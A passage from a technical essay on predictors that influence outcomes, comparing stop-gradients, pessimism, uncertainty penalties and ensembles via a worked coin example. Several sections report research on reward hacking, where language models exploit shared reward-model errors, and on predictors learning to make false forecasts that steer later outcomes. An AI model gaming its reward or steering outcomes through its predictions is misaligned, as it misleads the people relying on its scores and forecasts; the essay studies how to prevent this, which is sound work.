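The correction worked in small grid worlds. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the model such a low resolution that it blurred the edges of obstacles. The policy avoided the places where the model was wrong when the correction was used, but without it the policy tried to walk through a wall and never reached the goal.

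For larger robot tasks, they removed the correction from the policy's objective because it discouraged exploration and hurt performance. This version no longer has the guarantee, and its models learned some unrealistic physics, such as a puck that moved towards the robot arm before the arm touched it. Still, its policies did about as well on three locomotion tasks as those of Janner and colleagues' method, which fits its model to the data alone, and did better on four object-manipulation tasks. On a drawer-opening task, this version's value estimates were also more accurate and more stable. Joint training without the correction therefore does not always lead to worse exploitation, at least when the agent keeps collecting real data.

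### Optimism on purpose

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, add optimism to the model's training because they want the agent to explore. Their objective for the model is

α × (expected return in the model) + (average log-likelihood of the data).

This has the same form as the coin calculation, with the negative of the computed loss as the return and λ as α. The term was added, with α set to 0.0001, to DreamerV3, a widely used system that trains its policy on imagined rollouts.

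On 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, the average score rose from 97% to 153% of the human level. That average is misleading because two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 97% of the gain. Over the other 24, the average rose by less than two percentage points. The optimistic version did better on 14 games and worse on 11, with one tie. The Krull result also seems to depend on a few lucky runs, since the average of the middle half fell from 8,737 to 7,213. Adding the same term to another system, STORM, raised its average from 76% to 81%.

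The case for optimism is stronger where rewards are rare. On Private Eye, a game where the player can go a long time without scoring, the optimistic version scored nearly twice as much as plain DreamerV3 after 40 million samples. But too much optimism is harmful. With α at 0.1, the optimistic version performed poorly on a pole swing-up task.

Mete and colleagues explain why an agent might need a biased model. A model fitted only to data from the agent's own behaviour can be wrong about actions the agent never takes, even if it is right about all the actions the agent does take. If it underestimates the value of an untried action, no data will correct the error. Optimism leads the agent to try such actions, and the results then show whether the optimism was justified. Kumar and Becker proved in 1982 that, in a suitable setting, this leads to the true model and the best policy, provided α shrinks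 towards zero more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of observations.

Publishing an answer chosen with a biased model does not correct the bias. If a misrouted model leads the predictor to publish 0.833, people read it and the coin lands heads 76.7% of the time. The model predicts this rate for a published answer whatever the value of k, so the result gives no evidence about k. Kumar and Becker's schedule would help if a fixed share of answers stayed unread, because k would then fall towards zero along with λ. But if people read every answer, k rises to its limit for any positive λ.

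Another approach lets the model be optimistic only where the data are uncertain. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, estimate a range of plausible values for each prediction. Their agent then plans as if it had extra controls that could pick any value in that range. In a task where a pendulum must swing upright but effort costs reward, other methods left the pendulum hanging, while this one swung it up. For a coin whose every answer was read, all values of k from 0 to 0.2 are plausible, so the same method would pick 0.2 immediately. (Pessimism would pick the least favourable value instead.)

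### Concepts that carry more than their names

Designers may hope to prevent misrouting by giving each part of the model a fixed meaning, such as "the readers' reaction". Research on concept bottleneck models suggests that joint training can erode such meanings. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that make a prediction in two stages. The first estimates concepts that people understand, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs. The second uses only these estimates to predict the final result, such as the severity of arthritis. There are three ways to train them:

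- Independent training fits the second stage to the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits the first stage, and then fits the second to its estimates.
- Joint training fits both at once, with a weight that sets the balance between accurate concepts and an accurate final prediction.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained models with one concept at a time to test whether the concepts keep their meaning. A model that relies only on one concept can't predict the result better than someone who knows that concept exactly. Models trained independently or sequentially did about as well as this limit, but jointly trained models did better, so the supposed concept also carried other information about the result, which researchers call leakage.

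In a predictor, the counterfactual loss would correspond to the final prediction in a concept bottleneck, and the strength of each causal path would correspond to a concept. The comparison supports the general worry that a component's label does not determine what the component represents once another loss can change it. However, leaked information in a concept bottleneck is usually true and makes the final prediction more accurate, whereas misrouting misrepresents the influence and improves the prediction only as measured by the learned causal model.

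*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even when the stages were trained sequentially, so that the first stage never saw the final task. This happens because the first stage outputs probabilities instead of a plain yes or no, and these encode other features of the input. In one test, the final prediction was good even though the concepts were unrelated to the task. A predictor that takes a causal model's internal numbers as input could likewise pick up information that the designers meant to exclude, such as signs of how people will react to the answer.

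*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a leakage score based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The score compares how much knowing the learned concept reduces uncertainty about the result with how much knowing the true concept does. This requires true labels for the concepts. In the coin example, the label would be the true value of k, and anyone who already knew k wouldn't need the score.

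*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is often necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. A model that must recognize reptiles but has no concept for scales can only do well by encoding that information elsewhere. In a test on bird photographs, reducing the number of concepts did the most harm to models that restrict leakage. The paper also argues that models that leak can still respond correctly when an expert corrects a concept, if their training includes cases where all the concepts are set to their true values.

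This defence makes misrouting harder to spot. Causal models of readers and markets will also be incomplete, so joint training may alter their components for good reasons as well as bad ones.

### Limiting a path's strength in advance

Designers could also constrain the strength of certain paths while fitting the model. Researchers in algorithmic fairness use such constraints, for example to keep the effect of an applicant's sex on a hiring decision small along certain paths. For the coin, the result depends on which path the designers constrain.

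With the program's path limited to 0.05, joint training raises k only to 0.05. The predictor then outputs 0.639, and the model fits the record as well as before. The limit caps the damage, but choosing it requires knowing that the path is weak.

If they instead limit the readers' path to 0.05, perhaps because they underestimate the readers' influence, the two paths must still add up to 0.2 to match the record. With the baseline held at 0.6, the fit assigns the missing 0.15 to the program's path, and the predictor outputs 0.75. This happens even if the causal model is never trained on the counterfactual loss. A wrong constraint on one path moves the error to another, in this case the program's path, which the cut leaves in place.

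### Separate losses and stop-gradients

The most direct remedy is to fit the causal model to the data alone and use the counterfactual loss only for the predictor. This removes the push towards misrouting, but if every answer was read, the data still don't determine how the influence is split, and k depends on arbitrary details such as the model's starting point. A penalty on large coefficients would divide the influence evenly, at k = 0.1, and the predictor would answer 0.688. This is still steering, but much milder than at 0.833.

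If both parts belong to one computation, designers can separate the losses with a stop-gradient, an instruction that prevents a loss from updating a chosen part of a network. Its effect depends on where they put it.

In *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson put a stop gradient in front of the outcome. The predictor then improves its answer as if the chance of heads were fixed, although that chance is recomputed after each change. They show that the predictor can settle only on a self-consistent answer, which for the coin is 0.75. They describe this as a game between two parts of the system, where one chooses the answer and the other outputs what will happen given that answer. The game is in equilibrium only when the answer is self-consistent.

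They prefer this to a predictor that optimizes its influence, because this one reports what it believes and doesn't choose among self-consistent answers based on their consequences. But it doesn't give the counterfactual answer, which also requires a cut in the computation and a causal model that the counterfactual loss doesn't update. The table assumes that fitting the data alone gave k = 0.1.

| Where the designers block the loss | k | Answer |
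|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.2 | 0.833 |
| At the causal model's parameters | 0.1 | 0.688 |
| At the computed chance of heads | 0.1 | 0.667 |
| At the chance of heads, with no cut | none | 0.750 |

Blocking the loss at the computed chance of heads also protects the model's parameters, because the loss could reach them only through that number. It also stops the predictor from exploiting the influence that escapes the cut, so the answer is self-consistent within the model (0.667 = 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.667), though still wrong because the model is wrong. With k at 0, both middle rows would give 0.60.

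A stop-gradient works only if training follows gradients through the computation. Treutlein and Hudson point out that some methods instead try out answers and learn which score well. These methods treat the score as a single number, so they reward any effect the answer has on it. In the coin example, they would find 0.688 even with a stop-gradient at the computed chance of heads.

The counterfactual loss can also change the causal model's estimates through shared layers. If the predictor and the causal model use the same early layers to interpret a question, the loss changes those layers even when a stop-gradient protects the causal model's later ones. Completely separate networks prevent this, but the predictor still affects the causal model through the data, because the designers refit the model on records that the predictor's published answers produce.

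### Choosing between finished models

Even training separate networks with separate losses can produce a model that misroutes influence if the designers compare several versions and keep the one with the lowest counterfactual loss. Suppose they train ten pairs of models and predictors on a record in which every answer was read. The pairs fit the data equally well, and their values of k are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 0.2. The pair with the highest k has the lowest computed loss, so the designers keep it. Its k is about 0.18 on average, and at that value the predictor answers 0.80. This selection has much the same effect as training the causal model on the counterfactual loss, even though no gradient passed from that loss to the model. The same thing happens if the designers use the loss to choose among causal graphs or checkpoints (versions saved partway through training).

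Treutlein and Hudson make a similar point about searches over training settings. If the search compares settings by their accumulated loss, it favours those that get around the stop-gradient.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* contains the closest experiment to this, a small prediction test run alongside its recommender simulation. A predictor estimates two random quantities that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. The predictor can therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

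Predictors that learned by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make the false prediction. With the same loss, large populations often did when copies of the best predictors regularly replaced the worst, as in the recommender simulation. Larger populations and more frequent copying made the behaviour more common, as one would expect if selection caused it.

The effect appeared even when copying happened after every step, which leaves no time for a predictor to benefit from its earlier sacrifice. The researchers suggest that selection also picks up a correlation, since a predictor that makes the false prediction now probably made it a step ago too, and so tends to be in an easier world. They found a related effect without any selection, in a game where an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that learned the value of each move from experience, and was supposed to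 care only about the present reward, kept making the far-sighted move in three of five runs.

Moving predictors between environments removed most of the effect in these simple tests, but it would not help with misrouting. The coin's model gets its low loss from errors in its own arithmetic, and those errors move with the model to each new environment.

The experiment involved real influence on later outcomes but no causal model and no cut, so it supports only the claim about selection. It is good evidence that a search over finished predictors can find an incentive that their training kept hidden.

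Designers can avoid rewarding a model for making its own predictor score well by scoring all the candidates in one common model that none of them can change, but the winner then depends on that model's value of k. Scoring the candidates on real unread answers avoids this dependence too, and it reverses the preference. An answer of 0.80 has an expected loss of 0.28 on those answers, compared with 0.24 for an answer of 0.60. About 100 unread tosses would be enough to show the difference at two standard errors.

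## What do uncertainty penalties and pessimism achieve?

When people have read every recorded answer, designers can't tell from the data how much influence the cut fails to remove, however carefully they train the causal model. They can still change how the predictor uses that model. An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of behaviour for which the model's estimates seem uncertain. Pessimism optimizes for the worst case among the models that fit the data.

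Uncertainty penalties and pessimism both come from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from fixed records and no new data can correct an overestimate of an action's value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract from each value estimate an amount that grows with its uncertainty. The resulting policy avoids actions for which the records contain little information, including some good ones.

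### Subtracting the model's possible error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, looked for a number that a policy's real return can't fall below, so that raising this number is always safe. The derivation has four steps:

1. For each step that the policy takes inside the model, let G be the average real value of the situations the model predicts next, minus the average real value of those that would actually follow. Adding up γG over these steps, with the usual discounting, gives exactly the amount by which the model overestimates the return.
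2. Nobody can compute G, because it depends on real values. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no situation is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so G is at most the error in the model's probabilities divided by 1 − γ.
3. Suppose we have an error estimate u that is never below the model's true error. Replace each reward r with r − λu, where λ = γ/(1 − γ).
4. The return computed from these reduced rewards can't exceed the real return.

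With a discount factor of 0.9, λ is 9, so a possible error of one percentage point reduces the policy's reward by 0.09 at each step.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the highest penalized return has a real return of at least η(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π, where η(π) is the real return of π and ε(π) is the total uncertainty π accumulates in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate the return of π by up to λε(π), and the penalty subtracts another λε(π). The learned policy should therefore do about as well as the policy that produced the records, since the model is usually accurate in the states that policy visited.

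The proof needs a valid u, which nobody has. In practice, Yu and colleagues train several neural networks that each predict a mean and a spread for the next situation, and use the largest predicted spread as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they treat λ as a setting to tune.

They tested MOPO on D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO builds on a method by Janner and colleagues that has no penalty. That method averaged about 24 across 12 datasets, and MOPO averaged about 37. MOPO did better on 11 of the 12, although scores varied widely between training runs.

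A policy trained with the penalty can still go beyond recorded behaviour. In another test, the records came from a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run scored 2,312 on the new task. MOPO averaged 2,531, while the method without a penalty averaged 14.

### A state with no way out

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It calls an action in a given situation "known" if the model's probabilities for it are guaranteed to be accurate to within some margin α. Any other action sends the simulated agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays permanently and receives a fixed penalty at every step.

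A policy's return in this altered model can exceed its real return only by a small amount, which depends on α and on how well the designers know the starting situations. But it can be far lower than the real return, because a policy that would do well in reality gets a very low return in the model if it soon takes an unknown action.

Kidambi and colleagues label an action unknown when four networks disagree about its result by more than a threshold. (How well such disagreement tracks real error is a separate question.) On three of four simulated robots, planning in the same kind of model without HALT produced a policy that could get rapidly worse after a few hundred updates, as one would expect if it had begun to exploit the model. With HALT, real performance kept improving almost steadily, and the return in the altered model never rose far above the real return. This is fairly direct evidence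 that pessimism can prevent exploitation. Even so, the method without HALT often did as well as the best earlier methods that used no model.

On D4RL, Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64 for MOReL and 37 for MOPO. Yu and colleagues point out that, in principle, a gentler penalty has the advantage of letting the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

### Perfect models that made things worse

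If these penalties work by compensating for the model's errors, a better model should improve the results. Sims, Lu and colleagues tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by replacing the learned model with the true rules of the simulator. The model then had no errors, so every uncertainty penalty fell to zero. The table gives results on one kind of D4RL dataset for MOBILE, the leading uncertainty-penalty method at the time, and for RAVL, their own alternative.

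| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true rules | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to short rollouts. If rollouts start from recorded situations and last five steps, some situations can be reached only at the fifth step. Training uses the estimated values of these situations to update the estimates for earlier steps, but it never updates the values themselves, because no rollout continues from there. The policy learns to reach whichever of these situations the value function overrates, and the error spreads to all the other estimates.

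Two checks support this explanation. In the failing runs, rewards in the model stayed below 10, but they would have had to reach about 100 million for model error to explain the exploding value estimates. In a small test environment, correcting the values of 0.4% of the situations solved the problem. RAVL makes a similar correction without needing the correct values, by training several value functions and using the lowest estimate.

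On this view, the older penalties worked largely by accident, because models tend to be less certain far from the data, which is also where the unreachable situations lie. Sims and colleagues don't deny that model errors can do harm, but they note that learned models for the main D4RL tasks are already very accurate, and that a method could guard against both problems. Their explanation fits MOReL less well because MOReL can plan up to 500 steps ahead.

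The D4RL scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that penalties would help predictors. A forecast that affects the outcome through a single reaction needs no value function, so this problem can't arise, and part of the penalties' benefit for robots doesn't carry over. The problem could return for a forecast whose effects unfold over years, if designers simulate only the first few months and estimate the rest.

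### Averaging over the models

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) question whether pessimism is needed. A pessimistic method selects the policy with the highest worst-case return across the plausible models. Their method, NEUBAY, selects the policy with the highest average return across those models, weighting each model by its probability.

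They explain the difference with a two-armed gambling machine. The first arm pays out half the time, and every recorded play used it, so nothing is known about the second. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, an agent plays the first arm forever. An agent trained on the average tries the second arm, then settles on whichever seems better. Suppose it needs ten plays out of 100 to find out which is better. Compared with always playing the first arm, it wins about three fewer times if the second arm pays out 20% of the time, and about 30 more times if the second arm pays out 80% of the time.

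NEUBAY applies this to robots, using an ensemble of 100 learned models. Each rollout uses only one model, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer which kind of world it is in. NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty, but it ends a rollout when the model's uncertainty gets too high, much as Frauenknecht and colleagues do. The limit is the highest uncertainty found anywhere in the records. On most tasks, the longer rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps.

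Long rollouts matter because they reduce the method's reliance on the value function. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated value at the end of a rollout has a weight of 95% after five steps but only 8% after 256. When Ni and colleagues lowered the limit to end rollouts sooner, the average score on the main D4RL tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and value estimates were far too high. This result agrees with Sims and colleagues' diagnosis.

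| Group of tasks | NEUBAY | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For the last two groups, the comparison is with the best other model-based method. Ni and colleagues call NEUBAY competitive with leading pessimistic methods, which is fair for the first group but generous for AntMaze. NEUBAY achieved the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

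NEUBAY's success depended on the dataset. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY sometimes helped a great deal, raising one Hopper result from 54 to 106, but a strong penalty lowered the average. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) makes the related criticism that pessimism can keep a method from using its model's correct generalizations beyond the data.

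NEUBAY had two advantages in these experiments that a predictor would lack. The agent can learn about the second arm by playing it, whereas publishing an answer doesn't show a predictor how much influence escapes the cut. Ni and colleagues also tuned their method by its performance in the real environment, as is common in this field. Tuning a predictor this way on a counterfactual loss would require answers that nobody reads.

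### The worst case for a predictor

In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) apply pessimism to predictors that influence outcomes. They start from a model of how outcomes respond to the predictor, and consider every alternative whose outcome probabilities lie within a chosen distance of the model's. They then choose the predictor whose highest loss across these alternatives is lowest. If the true response is among the alternatives, the real loss can't exceed this worst-case loss.

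Xue and Sun score the predictor on outcomes its prediction has influenced, but the argument also works for a counterfactual loss. The mistaken model gives the unread coin a 0.675 chance of heads. For any answer above 0.5, the expected loss is higher when heads is less likely, so the worst alternative is the one closest to an even coin. Xue and Sun limit how far the alternatives can be from the model using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With a limit of 0.0124, the alternatives extend just far enough to include the true chance of 0.60, and the predictor gives that answer. With a limit of about 0.065 or more, they include an even coin, and the predictor answers 0.50.

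Pessimism corrects this error only because the model overestimated how predictable the coin is. If the model had estimated the chance at 0.60 when it was 0.675, pessimism would have moved the answer further from the truth.

The measure of distance matters too. Joint training can produce a model in which heads is certain. Every other coin is then infinitely far away by this measure, so the set contains only that model, whatever finite distance the designers allow. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) measures distance by how much probability has to move between outcomes and how far, so a set defined that way would include less certain coins.

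Now suppose the baseline is known to be 0.60, but k, the strength of the influence that survives the cut, could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Xue and Sun describe a similar gap in the data. If outcomes shift in proportion to the predictor's parameters, and designers have tried only a few settings, the data determine the effect only in the directions in which they varied the parameters.

The expected loss is 0.6 − (1.2 − k)q + (1 − 2k)q², as in the previous section. For answers above 0.5, a larger k lowers the loss, so the worst case is k = 0. The answer that minimizes the loss in that case is 0.60, the correct counterfactual answer. For answers below 0.5, the worst case is k = 0.2, but none of them has a lower worst-case loss than 0.60 does. In effect, pessimism removes the answer's influence wherever that influence would lower the loss, so the predictor gains nothing by steering the outcome.

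Averaging the loss over k gives a different result. If every value of k from 0 to 0.2 is equally likely, the average loss is the loss at k = 0.1, which is lowest at a prediction of 0.6875. The predictor still steers a little, because its prediction might influence the outcome and using that influence would lower its average loss. The best prediction depends on the weights. If designers give k = 0 a probability of 90% and k = 0.2 the remaining 10%, it is 0.615.

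The table compares the two methods in four cases. The excess loss, in brackets, is the loss at the real value of k minus the lowest possible loss at that value.

| Baseline | Range considered for k | Real k | Worst-case answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.600 (0) | 0.688 (0.008) |
| 0.60 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.600 (0.033) | 0.688 (0.013) |
| 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.639 (0.002) | 0.717 (0.014) |
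| 0.40 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.500 (0.010) | 0.438 (0.001) |

In the second row, the surviving path is real, and the designers left it in place because they want a forecast that includes its effect. Here pessimism makes the forecast less accurate. The pessimistic predictor answers 0.60, but the coin then lands heads 72% of the time. The average answer, 0.688, is closer to the chance of heads that results from it, about 74%.

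In the third row, the designers are wrongly convinced that some influence survives the cut, so the true value lies outside their range. The worst-case answer is only slightly wrong, but the guarantee fails because the real loss is 0.242, above the guaranteed maximum of 0.233.

In the fourth row, pessimism gives the wrong answer even though the range contains the true value of k. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the loss but doesn't ensure a correct answer. With a baseline of 0.40, the natural answers are below 0.5, where influence towards heads makes the coin harder to predict. The worst case there is the strongest influence, so the predictor answers 0.50, where its expected loss is 0.25 whatever k is. For this range of k, pessimism always gives the counterfactual answer when the baseline is at least 0.5, but usually doesn't when the baseline is lower.

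### Does a penalty create an incentive of its own?

Nobody appears to have tested an uncertainty penalty on a predictor with a counterfactual loss, so what follows is an inference from how such penalties work.

If the cut covers every path, a penalty like MOPO's doesn't change the answer, because the loss for every answer depends on the same unread case. For example, the model's uncertainty about whether the baseline is 0.60 or 0.675 adds the same penalty to every answer. MOReL's rule would send every answer to HALT.

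A penalty does affect the answer when some influence survives the cut. Suppose the predictor uses the middle value, k = 0.1, with a penalty for the uncertainty about k. The real chance of heads could differ from the computed one by up to 0.1q, and adding 0.1q to the computed loss is enough to make it an upper bound on the real loss. This penalty improves the best answer, lowering it from 0.688 to 0.625. But a penalty twice as large lowers it to 0.563, and one five times as large lowers it to 0.375. The model's uncertainty is lowest for an answer of zero, which has no effect on the coin, so a strong penalty pulls the predictor towards zero whatever the coin's real chances are.

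The error estimate that Yu and colleagues use in practice would have the opposite effect. It measures the predicted spread of the next situation, which includes real randomness as well as ignorance. A coin that is more likely to land heads has a smaller spread, so this penalty rewards the predictor for making the coin lopsided. With k at 0.1, adding the coin's standard deviation to the loss raises the best answer from 0.688 to 0.710.

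The incentive can return even with a perfect cut if designers compute the uncertainty for the world in which people read the answer, perhaps to avoid forecasts with unpredictable consequences. If all past answers lie between 0.70 and 0.80, the model is least uncertain about how readers respond to answers in that range. A penalty that grows by 0.002 for each percentage point below 0.70 is enough to move the best answer from 0.60 to 0.70. Similarly, if depositors' response to reassuring forecasts about a bank is well known and their response to alarming ones isn't, the penalty favours reassuring forecasts.

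The closest measured case is in recommender systems, where *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained recommenders inside a learned model of users. It found that pessimism favours the items and categories that already dominate the records, because the model's predictions are least uncertain for those. It also found, in logs from a video app and a music service, that users who saw more repetition were less likely to return the next day, even when compared only with equally active users. This correlation doesn't establish that repetition was the cause.

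Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by relaxing the penalty where the recorded recommendations had been varied. Their experiments support the claim that a penalty makes a system favour actions with familiar effects. The researchers did not test whether a penalty also leads a system to make people more predictable, which would be the greater concern for a predictor.

Designers could avoid this incentive by computing the uncertainty after the cut, with the same default answer as the loss. The penalty is then the same for every answer, so the predictor can't lower it by influencing anyone. It also no longer improves the answer, but designers can still use it to decide which questions the predictor should not answer.

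## When do ensembles fail to see the error?

An uncertainty penalty needs an estimate of how wrong the model might be. Designers usually get this estimate from an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. If the members' predictions are far apart, most of them must be wrong, but members that agree may still all have made the same mistake.

The usual method, called a deep ensemble, trains several neural networks on the same data with different random seeds. The seed sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the data. The spread of the networks' predictions serves as the measure of uncertainty. If five networks predict a coin's chance of heads as 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, the standard deviation is 0.014.

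Ensembles are good at detecting errors caused by scarce data. The networks' predictions agree where data are plentiful, because every network has to fit the same data, but differ where there are none, because each network extrapolates differently. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020) applies this idea to medical treatments, using one model for outcomes with the treatment and another for outcomes without it. Uncertainty about the treatment's effect rises wherever either model lacks data. If the "treatment" is publishing a forecast, such an ensemble should show high uncertainty about questions whose answers people have always read.

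Tests on learned simulators give mixed results. In a model of a robot's movements, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found a correlation of 0.995 between disagreement and error, even after accounting for the robot's speed and the difficulty of each episode. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested an ensemble of five and found a correlation of 0.678 in situations that the task's usual policy produces, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. Disagreement may therefore be least informative far from the data, where optimization tends to lead.

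Deep ensembles also leave out part of the uncertainty by design. All the members learn from the same dataset, so their spread doesn't show how the predictions would change with a different one. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that this omission is usually minor, because the randomness of training appears to account for most of the uncertainty. But Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, retrained networks on 20 fresh datasets and found that predictions varied more across those networks than across the members of a deep ensemble.

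Jiménez and colleagues show that an ensemble's uncertainty estimate can be low even where its predictions are systematically wrong. In one test, regularization kept the networks from learning a rapidly changing part of a curve. The networks all learned the same wrong shape and modeled their errors as noise, although the data there contained almost none. They recommend treating an ensemble's estimate as a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

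### Reward models with the same blind spots

Some of the first evidence on optimizing against ensembles came from reward models. A reward model is trained on judgements of which of two responses is better, and it then scores a language model's responses. A language model trained to get high scores can exploit the reward model's errors.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. For each prompt, they generated up to 12,500 responses and kept the one with the highest combined score. They saw no exploitation with the lowest score or the penalty, but they did see it with the mean when a quarter of the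 training labels were wrong.

Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced exploitation, but to end it Coste and colleagues also had to add a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably hurt performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements and reached a more negative conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed about the responses that optimization produced, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. On a summarization task, they compared the summaries that each method selected with those of the original language model:

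| Reward model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Even in the most varied ensembles, the reward models favored some of the same flaws. About 8% of the responses in one set of human judgements contained lists, compared with about 50% of the language model's responses after training against the ensemble. On the summarization task, summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the language model had moved far from the training data, to responses where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

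### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these results mathematically. Their subject is models that score responses, but the algebra applies to any ensemble. Suppose there are J members, each member's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The error of the ensemble's mean then has variance

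σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

Averaging shrinks the individual errors, because they partly cancel, but leaves the shared error as it was. The same formula gives the ensemble's effective size, the number of independent members whose mean would be equally accurate:

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

Five members with an error correlation of ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent members. Adding members raises this number towards 1/ρ, so no ensemble with this correlation is equivalent to more than 1.67 independent members.

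Disagreement, measured as the members' average squared distance from their mean, has an expected value of σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J if no member scores consistently higher or lower than the others. The table gives both quantities for five members, as multiples of σ².

| Error correlation | Effective size of five members | Limit for any number of members | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
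|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | none | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 3.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The last two columns always add up to 1, so for a fixed σ², the ensemble with the most disagreement has the most accurate mean. Disagreement is still a useful warning where data are scarce, because σ² is larger there and much of the increase comes from individual errors.

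An ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal the part of the error that all its members share. Suppose all five members score a response at 8. The response may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and every member may overrate it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is any statistic computed from them. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise.

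### How far a search can exploit the shared part

If a search keeps the best-scoring of K candidates, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the error in the ensemble mean. An error shared by every candidate adds to this gap but doesn't affect which one wins. The bound grows slowly with K, as in the optimizer's curse. The average loss in true quality, compared with the best available candidate, is at most 2√(2v log K).

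For five members with an error correlation of 0.6, the limit is 1.8σ with ten candidates and 3.1σ with 1,000. With 1,000 candidates, an unlimited number of members would lower the limit only to 2.9σ, while five members with independent errors would lower it to 1.7σ.

The limit assumes that very large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. The limit also holds for a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has tried. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can violate this condition by moving towards candidates that the ensemble scores too highly.

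A predictor that answers in whole percentages can give only 101 answers to each question, so the overstatement can't exceed about three standard deviations of the ensemble mean's error. It is probably much smaller, because a causal model makes almost the same error for answers of 60% and 61%. This is an inference from the theorem, and nobody appears to have tested it on predictors.

### Measurements of shared error

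Afrin and Shihab checked their formulas on simulated errors, where none of the 120 settings exceeded the limits, and then on real reward models. An ensemble of four reward models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5. With 32 candidates, its overestimate of the winner's quality was 33% smaller than a single reward model's for one language model and 46% smaller for another. But the loss in quality fell by only 10% and 16%.

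The reference for measuring these errors was another reward model, which also makes mistakes. Mistakes that only this model makes look like errors shared by all four members, so the ensemble's true effective size could be higher. Any errors it shares with the members cancel in the comparison, so the true size could also be lower.

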